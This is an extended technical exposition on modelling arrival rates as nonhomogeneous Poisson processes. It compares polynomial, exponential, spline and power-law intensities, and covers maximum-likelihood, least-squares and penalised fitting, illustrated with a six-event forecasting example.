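In *Modeling Time-Dependent Arrivals to Service Systems* (1988), Kao and Chang modeled the times of calls for online analysis of electrocardiograms, recorded at a hospital over several days. The call rate changed abruptly and often, in daily and weekly patterns. They found an exponential polynomial inadequate, even with sine terms in the exponent. They instead used a piecewise polynomial, which has a separate polynomial for each stretch of time and may jump where two stretches meet.

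A piecewise polynomial is convenient for the same reasons as a direct one. Its Λ is a sum of polynomial integrals, and the positivity conditions apply to each piece on its own interval. However, the modeller must also decide where the pieces begin and end. Morgan, Nelson and colleagues (2019) write in *A Spline-Based Method for Modelling and Generating a Nonhomogeneous Poisson Process* that Kao and Chang chose both the boundaries and the polynomial degrees subjectively.

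Extrapolation is a weak point of piecewise polynomials, because the last piece describes only the last stretch of data. In an example from Leemis (1991), *Nonparametric Estimation of the Cumulative Intensity Function for a Nonhomogeneous Poisson Process*, customers arrive at a lunch wagon at a rate that rises linearly from 1 an hour at 10 a.m. to 16 at 11:30, stays there until 12:30 and falls linearly to 4 at 2:30 p.m. Extending the last line would give a negative rate after 3:10 p.m.

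In the running example, the simplest piecewise curve has constant rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 a month over the three four-month periods. It needs an added rule to give a rate for month 13. If the last rate continues, the median wait is 0.92 months. If the year repeats, the rate drops back to 0.25 and the median wait is 2.77 months. Both rules fit the record equally well because they differ only after month 12.

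If a cycle is smooth, a sine term describes it with far fewer coefficients. Lee, Wilson and Crawford published the best-known version in 1991:

λ(t) = exp(α₀ + α₁t + … + αₙtⁿ + γ sin(ωt + φ)).

In this model, ω is 2π divided by the length of the cycle, φ sets the date of the peak and γ sets the size of the swing. They applied the model to storms at an offshore drilling site in the Arctic Sea. Leemis notes that the storm record had both a cycle and a trend. With γ = 0.5, the sine makes the rate at the peak e^(2γ), or 2.7, times the rate at the trough. The sine also raises the average rate by 6%, because the exponential increases the highs more than it reduces the lows.

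The intensity is again always positive, but Λ generally has to be computed by numerical integration. A sine or cosine added directly to the rate has a simple integral, as in Leemis's example λ(t) = 1 + cos t, where Λ(t) = t + sin t. The rate stays nonnegative only if the added term's amplitude is no larger than the rate it is added to.

Sine terms are most useful when the calendar gives the length of the cycle. *Experimental Evaluation of a Procedure for Estimating Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (1994) limited its tests of this family to cycles of known frequency. In a study of telephone calls, *Analysing Stochastic Call Demand with Time Varying Parameters*, the period of the sine proved difficult to set. A cycle also needs several repetitions in the record before anyone can tell it from a trend. The six events are compatible with a yearly season that peaks in month 10,

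λ(t) = 0.5 + 0.25 cos(2π(t − 10)/12),

and on that reading the rate is already falling at month 12.

### Splines

Kao and Chang's data had real jumps. Most rates change gradually, though, and Morgan and colleagues argue that interval boundaries are then never correct. A spline keeps the separate pieces but joins them smoothly. In a cubic spline, the pieces agree in value, slope and curvature at every knot. The convenient way to write one is

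λ(t) = Σ cₖ Bₖ(t),

where each Bₖ, a B-spline, is a fixed smooth bump that covers four neighbouring intervals between knots and is zero elsewhere. Λ(t) is the same sum with each bump replaced by its integral, so it too has a closed form.

Morgan and colleagues keep the rate from going negative by requiring every cₖ to be nonnegative, which they acknowledge is stronger than necessary. Requiring nonnegative Bernstein weights on each piece is also stronger than necessary but less restrictive, so Papp and Alizadeh recommend it instead. In *Arrival Rate Approximation by Nonnegative Cubic Splines* (2008), Alizadeh and colleagues had already used the exact method, which keeps an arrival rate nonnegative everywhere using semidefinite matrices.

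In their experiments, Morgan and colleagues used a spline made of 46 bumps for a 24-hour day, with a penalty to keep such a flexible curve from fitting noise. They had at least 15 simulated days of data. With only six events, a spline with more than two or three pieces would be hard to justify.

A spline has no obvious continuation after its last knot. In Morgan and colleagues' arrangement, the basis functions that overlap the end of the data fall to zero three knot intervals later, so evaluating their sum beyond that point gives a forecast rate of zero. Extending the last cubic piece is hardly better, because its leading coefficient depends heavily on a few late events. A natural spline, which continues as a straight line, is steadier, but it still reaches zero if the line slopes downwards.

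This difficulty does not arise with a daily cycle. Morgan and colleagues require the curve's value, slope and curvature at the end of the day to match those at the start, and the same curve is then the forecast for tomorrow. Splines are therefore much better suited to forecasting tomorrow's emergency arrivals than to extrapolating a single trend.

### The power law

Reliability engineers often use a formula that looks like a polynomial but has an adjustable exponent. NIST's *NHPP power law* gives it as

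Λ(t) = at^b, λ(t) = abt^(b−1).

The power-law rate is positive for all t > 0 when a and b are positive. Failures become less frequent over time if b is less than 1, as they do while engineers remove the faults of a new design, and more frequent if b is greater than 1. The rate can't rise and then fall, so the power law describes a lunchtime rush poorly.

Its long-run behaviour is milder than that of the other families. When b is below 1, the rate falls towards zero, but Λ still grows without limit, so another event is certain to occur. When b is between 1 and 2, the rate keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

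A power law needs a meaningful time zero because, unlike a line, it does not keep its form when the months are counted from a different date. For a machine, the natural time zero is the day it went into service. In the running example, time zero is only the day the record starts, so starting the record two months earlier would give a different curve.

### What happens after the data end

Far enough from the data, the highest power in a polynomial outweighs the others, so the sign of its coefficient determines the long-run forecast. In a direct polynomial that isn't constant, a positive leading coefficient makes the rate grow without limit, so the next event is certain to happen, while a negative one eventually makes the rate fall below zero, so the model is no longer valid.

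An exponential polynomial is always a valid intensity, but over time it either grows without bound or decays to zero, two cases that Lewis and Shedler call "quite distinct". For degree one with a negative α₁, the expected number of events after time t is λ(t)/|α₁|, and the probability of no more events is exp(−λ(t)/|α₁|). The decaying rate of the repaired machine was an example.

The table compares six curves for the example. Each curve has hand-picked coefficients that give six expected events in the first twelve months. The record has one, two and three events in the three periods.

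| Intensity | Expected, months 0–4 / 4–8 / 8–12 | Median wait from month 12 (months) | Rate at month 24 | Expected events, months 12–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, 0.2 + 0.05t | 1.2 / 2.0 / 2.8 | 0.84 | 1.40 | 13.2 |
| Direct quadratic, t(24 − t)/192 | 0.9 / 2.2 / 2.9 | 0.93 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Exponential, degree one, 0.259e^(0.1t) | 1.3 / 1.9 / 2.8 | 0.78 | 2.85 | 19.9 |
| Exponential, degree two, 0.749e^(−(t−12)²/98) | 1.1 / 2.1 / 2.8 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 6.0 |
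| Power law, Λ = 0.144t^1.5 | 1.2 / 2.1 / 2.7 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 11.0 |
| Yearly season, peak in month 10 | 1.6 / 1.6 / 2.8 | 1.27 | 0.63 | 6.0 |

The first five curves put the median date of the next event within five days of one another. The choice among them hardly matters if only that date is needed, and the line is the easiest to work with. It matters more whether the rise is a trend or seasonal, and knowledge of the events is a better guide to that than the six dates. Over the next year, the expected number of events ranges from 6 to 20 across the five trend curves.

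More careful fitting would not remove this disagreement. Adding 0.002t(t − 12) to the exponent of the degree-one curve leaves the rate unchanged at months 0 and 12 and lowers it by at most 7% in between, which no test on six events could detect. But it makes the rate 78% higher at month 24 and 5.6 times as high at month 36. Subtracting the same term divides the rate by 1.78 and 5.6 at those months, and in the long run the forecast rate falls toward zero instead of growing without bound.

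## Fitting the coefficients by maximum likelihood

Instead of picking the coefficients by hand, we can use maximum likelihood to find the ones that give the observed record the highest probability density. For the six events, the fitted line is close to the hand-drawn one, and its likelihood is only slightly higher than that of a constant rate.

### The density of a record of dates

Rasmussen (2018), in *Lecture Notes*, builds the density one event at a time. The first event contributes λ(t₁) e^(−Λ(0,t₁)), which is the density of a first wait of length t₁. The second contributes λ(t₂) e^(−Λ(t₁,t₂)), and so on to the nth. The record also shows that nothing happened between the last event and the end of the window at T, which has probability e^(−Λ(tₙ,T)). When we multiply all these factors, the exponents join into a single integral over the window. Taking logarithms gives the log-likelihood,

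ℓ = Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt.

The sum is large when the intensity is high at the times the events occurred. The integral is the expected number of events, and subtracting it penalises a high intensity at other times. Without the integral, the best fit would be an infinite intensity.

The factor for the event-free time after the last event is easy to forget. In the example it covers only the half month from 11.5 to 12, but leaving it out amounts to ending the window at the last event, which raises the best-fitting line's rate at month 12 from 0.87 to 0.99 a month.

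For a constant rate, the log-likelihood is ℓ = n log λ − λT, which is highest at λ = n/T. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore the obvious one, 0.5 events a month, where ℓ = −10.16. This value means little alone because it would change if we measured time in days, but the difference in log-likelihood between two models of the same record doesn't depend on the unit.

### Why there is only one peak

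For a direct polynomial, each λ(tᵢ) is a linear function of the coefficients. The logarithm of a linear function is concave, meaning that it curves downwards, and so is a sum of such logarithms. The integral is linear in the coefficients and adds no curvature. Barrack and Preston (2017), in *Classification and clustering for observations of event time data*, prove the same thing for splines from the second derivatives of −ℓ. For basis functions B₁, B₂ and so on, these are

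Σᵢ Bⱼ(tᵢ) Bₖ(tᵢ) / λ(tᵢ)²,

which form a matrix of the type XᵀX, and such a matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Requiring the rate to be nonnegative does not spoil this, because an average of two nonnegative intensities is also nonnegative.

With an exponential polynomial, log λ(tᵢ) is instead linear in the coefficients, and the curvature comes from the integral of an exponential, which is convex and is subtracted.

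*Maximum likelihood estimation of cascade point-process neural encoding models* (Paninski, 2004) gives a condition that covers both cases. If the intensity is f(u), where u is linear in the coefficients, then ℓ is concave whenever f is convex and log f is concave. One example in the paper is the function that equals e^u for negative u and 1 + u otherwise. It is positive everywhere, like an exponential polynomial, but at high rates it grows only linearly in u, which makes it an appealing compromise for extrapolation. Squaring a polynomial also prevents negative rates, but it fails the condition. A polynomial and its negative have the same square, so the likelihood has at least two peaks.

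When the log-likelihood is concave, any method that keeps increasing it will reach the global maximum from any starting point. Zheng and Glynn (2017), in *Fitting Continuous Piecewise Linear Poisson Intensities via Maximum Likelihood and Least Squares*, report that their program handles tens of thousands of observations and up to hundreds of coefficients.

The maximum must usually be found numerically because there is no formula for it, as Lancaster University's *The EF likelihood and ML estimation* notes for counts with an exponential trend. The power law is an exception, with a fitted exponent of n / Σ log(T/tᵢ), or 1.61 in the example. If the rate is the exponential of a polynomial of degree three or more, the computer must also approximate the integral at every step of the search. Mena and Paninski (2014), in *On quadrature methods for refractory point process likelihoods*, stress that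 such fits rely heavily on accurate values of the log-likelihood and its derivatives.

Direct polynomials can be integrated exactly, but they can drop below zero between events. The logarithms keep the rate positive only at the event dates, and a negative stretch between them raises ℓ by making the integral smaller. In the example, a polynomial of degree six can pass through fixed values at all six dates while its integral falls without limit, so the likelihood has no maximum. The fit therefore has to include the positivity constraints. One way to apply them, which *Deep spatio-temporal point processes* (2025) recommends for much larger models, is to add a log barrier, a term that becomes prohibitive as the rate approaches zero anywhere in the window.

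### A line through six events

For λ(t) = a + bt, setting the derivatives of ℓ to zero gives

Σ 1/λ(tᵢ) = T and Σ tᵢ/λ(tᵢ) = T²/2.

Multiplying the first equation by a, the second by b and adding them gives

aT + bT²/2 = n,

so the fitted line expects exactly as many events as happened. Zheng and Glynn prove this for their own curves by rescaling. Multiplying the whole intensity by r changes ℓ by n log r − (r − 1)Λ(0,T), and r = 1 can be the best choice only if Λ(0,T) = n. Their argument works even when a positivity constraint is active.

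In the example, 12a + 72b = 6, so a = 0.5 − 6b and the line is 0.5 + b(t − 6). Only the slope is left to find, from

Σ (tᵢ − 6) / (0.5 + b(tᵢ − 6)) = 0.

The left side is 0.23 at b = 0.061 and −0.12 at b = 0.062, so the solution is b of about 0.0617. Then a is about 0.13, the rate at month 12 is about 0.87, and the median wait is 0.78 months.

| Intensity | Rate at month 12 | Log-likelihood | Median wait (months) |
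|---|---|---|---|
| Falling line, 0.8 − 0.05t | 0.20 | −11.50 | none |
| Constant, 0.5 | 0.50 | −10.16 | 1.39 |
| Hand-drawn line, 0.2 + 0.05t | 0.80 | −9.64 | 0.84 |
| Fitted line, 0.13 + 0.062t | 0.87 | −9.62 | 0.78 |
| Steepest line, t/12 | 1.00 | −9.72 | 0.67 |
| Fitted exponential, 0.220e^(0.122t) | 0.95 | −9.65 | 0.70 |
| Fitted power law, Λ = 0.109t^1.61 | 0.81 | −9.57 | 0.84 |

The usual way to compare the fitted line with the constant rate is the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the difference between their log-likelihoods. Here it is 2 × (10.16 − 9.62), or about 1.1. Glynn and Zheng (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Non-Stationary Arrival Models with a Linear Trend*, show that when there is no trend, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. Testing only for a rise lowers the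 threshold to 2.71. The statistic is well below both thresholds, so we can't tell from these data whether the median wait is 0.78 months or 1.39.

Glynn and Zheng's result holds as the base rate grows large, but the base rate here is only 0.5 a month. We can calculate the probability exactly instead, because under a constant rate the six dates are independent and uniform over the year. Their average in the record is month 7.4, and a constant rate would produce an average that late or later 16% of the time, so the approximation was not the problem.

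Six events are too few to conclude that the rate is constant. If the true intensity were t/12, the steepest line that gives six expected events and never goes negative, the statistic comparing it with the constant rate would average only 2.3, so six events would often fail to reveal even that trend. A record with the same pattern as the observed one would need about 22 events to reach 3.84, the 5% threshold. The data are also compatible with a wide range of lines. The table's falling line, the mirror image of the hand-drawn one, has a statistic of 3.76 against the best line, so the test just fails to reject a rate that has been dropping all year. That line gives only 0.4 further expected events before it reaches zero at month 16, so another event is less likely than not and the wait has no median.

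The test is far more useful with more data. Glynn and Zheng applied it to half a year of daily demand for six products from an online shop, each with more than 10,000 sales. The statistic was below 0.01 for two products and between 22 and 137 for the other four. For those four, a line fitted to the latest 90 days predicted the next week's daily demand with average errors of 11% to 33%, compared with 24% to 58% for the 90-day average. For the two products without a trend, the 90-day average did slightly better than the line.

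The same test can choose the degree of a polynomial by adding terms as long as each one significantly improves the fit. *Experimental Evaluation of a Procedure for Estimating Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes* evaluates a procedure of this kind for exponential polynomials. Such a procedure would stop at degree zero, a constant rate, for the six events. This is a sensible description of the evidence, but it may not be a sensible forecast.

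### Least squares without a search

Least squares looks for the intensity with the smallest squared distance from the true one, λ*. Expanding the square gives

∫(λ − λ*)² dt = ∫λ² dt − 2∫λλ* dt + a constant.

The middle integral contains the unknown λ*, but the sum of λ over the event dates has exactly that integral as its expected value. The criterion to minimise is therefore

∫₀ᵀ λ(t)² dt − 2 Σ λ(tᵢ).

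For a direct polynomial this is quadratic in the coefficients, and the minimum comes from a set of linear equations. For the line they are

12a + 72b = 6 and 72a + 576b = 44.5,

where 44.5 is the sum of the six dates. The solution is a = 0.146 and b = 0.059, with a rate of 0.85 at month 12 and a median wait of 0.79 months. The forecast is within half a day of the one from maximum likelihood, and a pocket calculator is enough to get it.

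Maximum likelihood weights each event in proportion to 1/λ, while least squares weights all events equally. Under maximum likelihood, the lone event at month 2 therefore has more than three times the weight of the one at month 11.5. Weighting by 1/λ is more efficient because counts vary less when the rate is low, so a departure of the same size from the expected count is more informative there.

*Deep spatio-temporal point processes* adds that the least-squares criterion is numerically steadier when the rate is close to zero, because it has no logarithm, but that it may penalise very low rates too little for the same reason. A rate fitted by least squares can also be negative, even at the date of an event. *Concentration inequalities for Poisson point processes with application to adaptive intensity estimation* (2016) notes that its own estimator can be negative and suggests a nonnegative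 version for practical use.

### When the record contains only counts

Many records give the number of events per day or per month without the exact times. If interval i has yᵢ events and the model expects μᵢ, then, apart from a constant,

ℓ = Σ (yᵢ log μᵢ − μᵢ).

This is the log-likelihood of Poisson regression, which every major statistics package can fit. *A Time To Event Framework For Multi-touch Attribution* (2020), which models purchases by people who have seen advertisements, describes the set-up for a rate that is constant within each interval. The count is the response and the interval's length is an offset, a known multiplier with no coefficient to estimate. If the rate is a straight line, μᵢ is exactly the length times the rate at the midpoint. An exponential polynomial uses the usual logarithmic link, and a direct polynomial needs the less common identity link.

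The example has one, two and three events in its three four-month periods. The line 0.125 + 0.0625t gives exactly those expected counts, so it is the best fit by either method. It gives a median wait of 0.77 months, which differs by only a few hours from the forecast made with the exact dates.

That agreement is partly luck, but Massey, Parker and Whitt (1996), in *Estimating the parameters of a nonhomogeneous Poisson process with linear rate*, found something similar in simulations. Fits from only two or three intervals were more variable, but using more than ten usually added little. They also proved that maximum likelihood gives the same estimates as a weighted least-squares fit that repeatedly updates its weights from the fitted rates. Ordinary least squares was about as good unless the rate was near zero at one end of the window, where maximum likelihood was significantly better. The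 fitted line for the six events starts at 0.13, which is fairly close to that case.

Zheng and Glynn compared the two methods on curves made of joined straight lines. They simulated 10, 40 or 160 days of hourly counts from such a curve, fitted six pieces, and repeated this 1,000 times. They then did the same with a smooth curve that straight pieces cannot match exactly, using 12 two-hour counts a day and 12 pieces. The table gives the average area between the fitted and true curves.

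| True curve and days of data | Maximum likelihood | Least squares | Constant rate in each interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight pieces, 10 | 42.6 | 45.1 | 356.9 |
| Straight pieces, 40 | 20.0 | 21.9 | 349.9 |
| Straight pieces, 160 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 348.1 |
| Smooth, 10 | 46.6 | 50.0 | 102.2 |
| Smooth, 40 | 30.6 | 32.6 | 94.0 |
| Smooth, 160 | 24.6 | 23.9 | 91.3 |

Maximum likelihood was better in five of the six comparisons, by 2% to 9%. The choice of curve mattered far more than the fitting method. Constant rates hardly improved with more data, because their error came from the steps themselves.

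Zheng and Glynn show that, given enough days, both methods find the right curve even if the counts aren't Poisson, as long as the model for the average count is correct. If the true curve lies outside the chosen family, maximum likelihood converges to the member closest to it in relative entropy, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Any significance test on the fit still needs the Poisson assumption, because clustered events make a trend look better supported than it is.

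The case for maximum likelihood is somewhat stronger when there are few events. *Parametric estimation of Hawkes processes based on ordinary least squares* (2026) compares it with least squares on simulated self-exciting processes. Maximum likelihood consistently had the smaller error when the background rate was lowered from 5 to 1. The paper attributes this to maximum likelihood's use of exact event times, which least squares on a time grid discards.

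A third approach to counts requires the curve to reproduce every one. Nicol and Leemis (2014), in *A Continuous Piecewise-Linear NHPP Intensity Function Estimator*, find the smoothest joined line segments that do so. Zheng and Glynn tested an earlier method with the same requirement, and its error was between 1.3 and 6.5 times that of maximum likelihood, probably because it also reproduces the noise. In Nicol and Leemis's own example, calls to a call centre averaged 70.6 and 70.2 in the last two hours of the day, after a long decline, yet the fitted curve turned upwards in the final hour. They call this potentially problematic. For forecasters it is more worrying than the larger error, because a forecast that starts from the end of the curve would carry the upturn forward.

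### Powers of t and Legendre polynomials

The least-squares equations for the line have a coefficient matrix with entries 12, 72, 72 and 576. The basis functions are 1 and t, and each entry is the integral of the product of two of them, possibly the same one twice, which measures how much they overlap. If time runs from 0 to 1, the entry for tʲ and tᵏ is 1/(j + k + 1). These fractions form the Hilbert matrix, a standard example of one that is hard to invert.

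The coefficients are hard to compute accurately because high powers of t have similar shapes. On [0, 1], t⁴ and t⁵ are both nearly flat and then rise steeply to 1, so slightly increasing one coefficient and decreasing the other barely changes the curve. The condition number is the largest factor by which solving the equations can magnify a relative error. For a line it is 19. At degree five it is about 1.5 × 10⁷, enough to lose all seven or so digits of single precision. At degree ten, the minimum for five daily peaks, it is about 5 × 10¹⁴, which leaves only one or two reliable digits in double precision. If time is left in months instead of rescaled to [0, 1], the condition number is higher still, reaching 198 even for a line.

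Maximum likelihood has the same problem, because the log-likelihood's matrix of second derivatives is a weighted version of the overlap matrix. The log-likelihood is still concave, but its maximum lies on a long, narrow ridge, where simple hill-climbing methods progress very slowly.

Legendre polynomials remove the problem by spanning the same curves with functions that do not overlap. With u = 2t/T − 1, which runs from −1 to 1 over the window, the first three are

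P₀ = 1, P₁ = u and P₂ = (3u² − 1)/2,

and the integral of the product of any two different ones is zero. After rescaling, the overlap matrix is the identity and the condition number is 1. The integrals stay simple too. As *Analysis and conditional optimization of projection estimates for distribution of random variable* (2025) points out, the integral of each Legendre polynomial is a combination of its two neighbours, so the cumulative intensity is as easy to compute as before.

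Least squares then needs no equations at all. The coefficient of Pⱼ is

(2j + 1)/T × Σ Pⱼ(uᵢ),

a sum over the events. For the example this gives 0.5 + 0.354u, the same line as before. A quadratic adds 0.022P₂ and leaves the first two coefficients alone, whereas with powers of t every coefficient would change. If the rate were constant, chance alone would give the new coefficient a standard deviation of 0.46, so the record contains no sign of curvature.

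### How large the errors are

Moore and Davenport (2018), in *Estimation of Poisson arrival processes under linear models*, prove a bound on the error of maximum likelihood when the intensity is a combination of known basis functions. The bound depends on the overlap matrix G, and a large-sample calculation shows how. The covariance matrix of the fitted coefficients is approximately the inverse of ∫BBᵀ/λ dt, where B is the list of basis functions. If the rate stays between λ_min and λ_max, the expected total squared error of the coefficients therefore lies between

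λ_min × trace(G⁻¹) and λ_max × trace(G⁻¹).

Moore and Davenport's guarantee holds for finite records. They describe it as near-optimal except for its dependence on the rate's dynamic range (the ratio of its highest value to its lowest), and they then show how to remove that dependence. The guarantee also requires a minimum rate, and the example's rate of about half an event a month is below it.

The trace depends heavily on the choice of basis. At degree five on [0, 1], it is about 9.3 million for powers of t and 6 for rescaled Legendre polynomials. The fitted curve is the same in both cases, because the huge errors in the coefficients of the powers almost cancel when we add the terms. Either basis therefore works for forecasting, if the arithmetic is accurate enough. But it makes no sense to interpret the coefficient of t⁴ on its own, or to round it.

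What changes the curve's error is the number of coefficients, p. For least squares without constraints and a constant true rate, the error has an exact formula. Over the whole window, the typical error as a share of the rate is √(p/n), where n is the expected number of events. At the end of the window it is p/√n, because the data there lie on one side only. With six expected events:

| Fitted curve | Typical error over the window | Typical error at month 12 |
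|---|---|---|
| Constant | 41% | 41% |
| Line | 58% | 82% |
| Quadratic | 71% | 122% |
| Degree five | 100% | 245% |

Only the last column matters for forecasting the next event, because every forecast starts from the rate at month 12. Estimating that rate to within about 20% takes 25 events with a constant, 100 with a line and 225 with a quadratic.

Maximizing the likelihood does not prevent a forecaster from using too many coefficients, because adding one can never lower the maximum. In the extreme, an intensity that is zero except for a one-day spike of area 1 at each event has a log-likelihood of about 14, compared with −9.6 for the fitted line, but it implies that no event will ever happen again. To use a flexible curve with a short record, a forecaster has to add something to the criterion, usually a penalty on the coefficients.

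## Regularised regression for the coefficients

Regularisation subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood, so an extra bend in the curve must raise the log-likelihood by more than it raises the penalty. Every penalty favours some shapes over others, which amounts to an assumption about the true intensity. In a short record, this assumption can change the forecast substantially. For the six events, a penalty on the slope of the fitted line can put the median wait anywhere between 0.78 and 1.39 months.

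### What each penalty assumes

Write β₁, β₂ and so on for the coefficients other than the constant. Four penalties are common:

- Ridge subtracts (κ/2) Σ βⱼ². It suits an intensity to which many terms contribute a little.
- The lasso subtracts μ Σ |βⱼ|. It suits an intensity that a few terms describe almost completely.
- The elastic net subtracts both. It suits an intensity whose few important terms resemble one another, as t⁴ and t⁵ do. The lasso alone tends to keep one of them and drop the other more or less arbitrarily.
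- A roughness penalty subtracts (θ/2) ∫ λ″(t)² dt, where λ″ is the second derivative. It suits an intensity whose slope changes slowly, whatever its coefficients are.

The numbers κ, μ and θ set the strength of the penalties. The constant term is usually not penalised, because shrinking it would pull the whole rate towards zero and make the predicted next event later. All four penalties are convex, so a log-likelihood with a single peak still has a single peak after they are applied. Ridge also makes the computation more stable when powers of t are strongly correlated.

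Sancetta (2017), in *Estimation for the Prediction of Point Processes with Many Covariates*, notes that a tighter ridge penalty makes every coefficient small but none zero, while a tighter lasso penalty leaves only a few nonzero. The ridge penalty barely increases when a coefficient first moves away from zero, so every term stays in the model. The lasso penalty increases by μ per unit from the start, so a term stays out unless increasing the size of its coefficient from zero raises the log-likelihood by more than μ per unit.

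The lasso is most useful when there are many candidate terms. Sancetta modelled trades in New Zealand dollar futures using more than a thousand candidate variables but only about a thousand trades, and found that suitably constrained large models could predict later trades better. The lasso is less useful for a polynomial in time, which has only a few terms.

One could also penalise the number of nonzero coefficients directly. Sturm and Sbalzarini (2025), in *Robust Variable Selection for Spatial Point Processes Observed with Noise*, prefer this because the lasso tends to overfit noisy data. The exact problem is NP-hard, so they compute approximate solutions, and they refit the model to many random subsamples to see which variables it selects reliably. For a polynomial of degree five, there are only 32 subsets of terms to try, so the exact problem can be solved by checking them all.

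A penalty can also apply to groups of coefficients. *Marked point processes intensity estimation using sparse group Lasso method* (Artis, Choiruddin and colleagues, 2026) applies such a penalty to the demographic, social and economic variables that might explain where French banks have their branches. In a model of events over time, the sine and cosine terms of one cycle form a natural group, because keeping only one of them would fix the date of the peak in advance.

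### A ridge penalty on six events

Take the line λ(t) = a + b(t − 6), with a free and a penalty of (κ/2)b² on the slope. Centring time at month 6 doesn't change the fitted line, but it simplifies the sums. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

Σ 1/λ(tᵢ) = 12 and Σ (tᵢ − 6)/λ(tᵢ) = κb.

Combining these as we did for the unpenalised line gives 12a + κb² = 6. The expected number of events under the penalised line is therefore slightly lower than the actual number, 5.8 instead of 6 when κ is 100.

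| κ | Slope b | Rate at month 12 | Median wait (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.062 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.57 | 1.21 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50 | 1.39 |

A simple formula reproduces the slopes closely:

b ≈ 0.0617 × 286/(286 + κ).

The curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak is 286, which measures how much information the six events give about the slope. A penalty of κ = 286 would halve the slope. With ten comparable years of data, the curvature would be ten times as large, and κ = 100 would lower the slope by only about 3%.

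The ridge penalty can be interpreted as a prior belief about the slope b, because (κ/2)b² is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a normal density with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√κ. Setting κ = 100 therefore corresponds to believing that the slope is probably within about 0.1 of zero. This belief is mild, since a line with six expected events goes negative somewhere in the window once its slope exceeds 0.083. The penalty still shrinks the estimated slope by a quarter, because the data alone determine the slope only to within about 0.06.

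A lasso with μ = 4.6 gives the same line as ridge with κ = 100. At b = 0 the log-likelihood rises at a rate of 8.5/0.5 = 17 per unit of slope, so any μ of 17 or more sets the slope to exactly zero, whereas increasing the ridge penalty only brings it closer to zero.

### Units, origins and dropped powers

A penalty on raw coefficients depends on the units of time. If the forecaster measures time in years instead of months, the slope b becomes 144b and its square is 20,736 times as large, while the log-likelihood changes only by a constant. Keeping κ at 100 therefore flattens the line almost completely and raises the median wait from 0.89 to 1.39 months.

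Changing the time unit from months to years multiplies the squared coefficient of t by 12⁴ (20,736) and that of t² by 12⁶. If only the coefficient of t is penalised, dividing κ by 20,736 offsets the change. When both are penalised, no single κ restores the original balance between them.

The lasso has a similar problem. When t is measured in months, raising the rate by 0.6 over the year incurs a penalty of 0.05μ through t, 0.0042μ through t² and 0.00035μ through t³. A lasso on raw powers of months therefore favours the highest power available, which is the worst one to extrapolate. When t is in years, the three penalties are equal.

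The linear coefficient also depends on where time starts. If time is measured from month d, the linear coefficient of a + bt + ct² becomes b + 2cd, the slope of the curve at month d. Dropping the linear term while keeping the quadratic one therefore forces the curve to be flat at the origin, and we can't infer from the missing term whether the rate has a trend.

The table shows how this affects the example. For each choice of time zero, the forecaster fits a quadratic in months with a very strong lasso penalty, weakens the penalty until the first term enters, and refits that term by maximum likelihood.

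| Time zero | First term to enter | Log-likelihood | Median wait (months) | Rate at month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | t² | −9.67 | 0.69 | 3.07 |
| Month 6 | t − 6 | −9.62 | 0.78 | 1.61 |
| Month 12 | (t − 12)² | −9.61 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The three curves fit about equally well. The last one levels off at month 12 only because someone started counting then, and its rate is almost zero a year later.

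One remedy is to weight each coefficient by the standard deviation of its term, which Sancetta suggests to give all terms the same importance. Over the twelve months, t has a standard deviation of 3.5 and t² one of 43. With these weights the units no longer matter, and the linear term enters first from all three origins, though only narrowly from months 0 and 12. Sancetta's other example, for a variable between 0 and 1, weights the coefficient of the jth power by j!, so the coefficient of the fourth power has a weight of 24. These weights suit functions whose derivatives of every order are at most one.

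Legendre polynomials on the window are a more thorough remedy. With them, the choice of origin no longer matters, and dropping the second polynomial is an assumption about the rate, namely that the curve has no overall bend. In the example, the linear polynomial enters the model when the penalty falls to 2.8, while the quadratic one, tested on its own, enters only at 0.1. But the polynomials are rescaled as the window grows, so each new month of data slightly changes the assumption behind the penalty. Someone who has to use raw powers can at least avoid dropping a lower power while keeping a higher one.

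### Penalising the curve itself

A roughness penalty avoids these problems. The integral of λ″² is the same from any origin, and a change of units only multiplies it by a constant, which θ can absorb. Morgan and colleagues fit their spline to m days of arrivals by maximising

Σ log λ(tᵢ) − m ∫ λ(t) dt − (θ/2) ∫ λ″(t)² dt.

For a spline, the penalty is a quadratic function of the coefficients. Its matrix depends only on the knots, so a program can calculate it once and then add the penalty with almost no extra computation, as Bellomo and colleagues point out. They also warn that, although a cubic spline is the exact best curve under this penalty in ordinary regression, no such theorem holds for event times.

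Morgan and colleagues write that the rate becomes constant as θ grows without limit. This is true for their daily cycles because they require each day to end with the value and slope it began with. Without this requirement, very heavy smoothing produces the best-fitting straight line, which need not be flat. A straight line has a second derivative of zero however steep it is, so its penalty is zero.

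When the data are weak, the forecast follows a shape that incurs no penalty. If the penalty is on the first derivative, that shape is a constant. If it is on the second derivative, the shape is a straight line when the penalty applies to λ and an exponential when it applies to log λ. In the example, the constant, the line and the exponential imply 6, 15 and 26 events over the following year, although each incurs no penalty under its own criterion.

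Penalised B-splines, or P-splines, make this choice explicit. They penalise differences between neighbouring spline coefficients instead of an integral. With evenly spaced knots, a penalty on first differences leaves constants unpenalised, and one on second differences also leaves straight lines unpenalised. *Modelling and short-term forecasting of seasonal mortality* (2025) uses P-splines in a Poisson model, with separate penalty strengths for the trend and the changing size of the seasonal swing, so the season can be smoothed heavily without flattening the trend. The two penalties can also use differences of different orders.

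### An information criterion for the strength

To choose θ, Morgan and colleagues minimise the regularisation information criterion,

RIC = −2ℓ + 2e,

where e is the effective number of coefficients. They compute e as the trace of I J⁻¹, in which I is the matrix of curvatures of the log-likelihood and J the same matrix for the penalised version. Without a penalty the matrices are equal and e is simply the number of coefficients. A penalty makes J larger and e smaller. The search starts from a large θ and halves it until the criterion stops falling, and then looks more closely at the last interval. The criterion can have several local minima, though this caused little trouble in practice.

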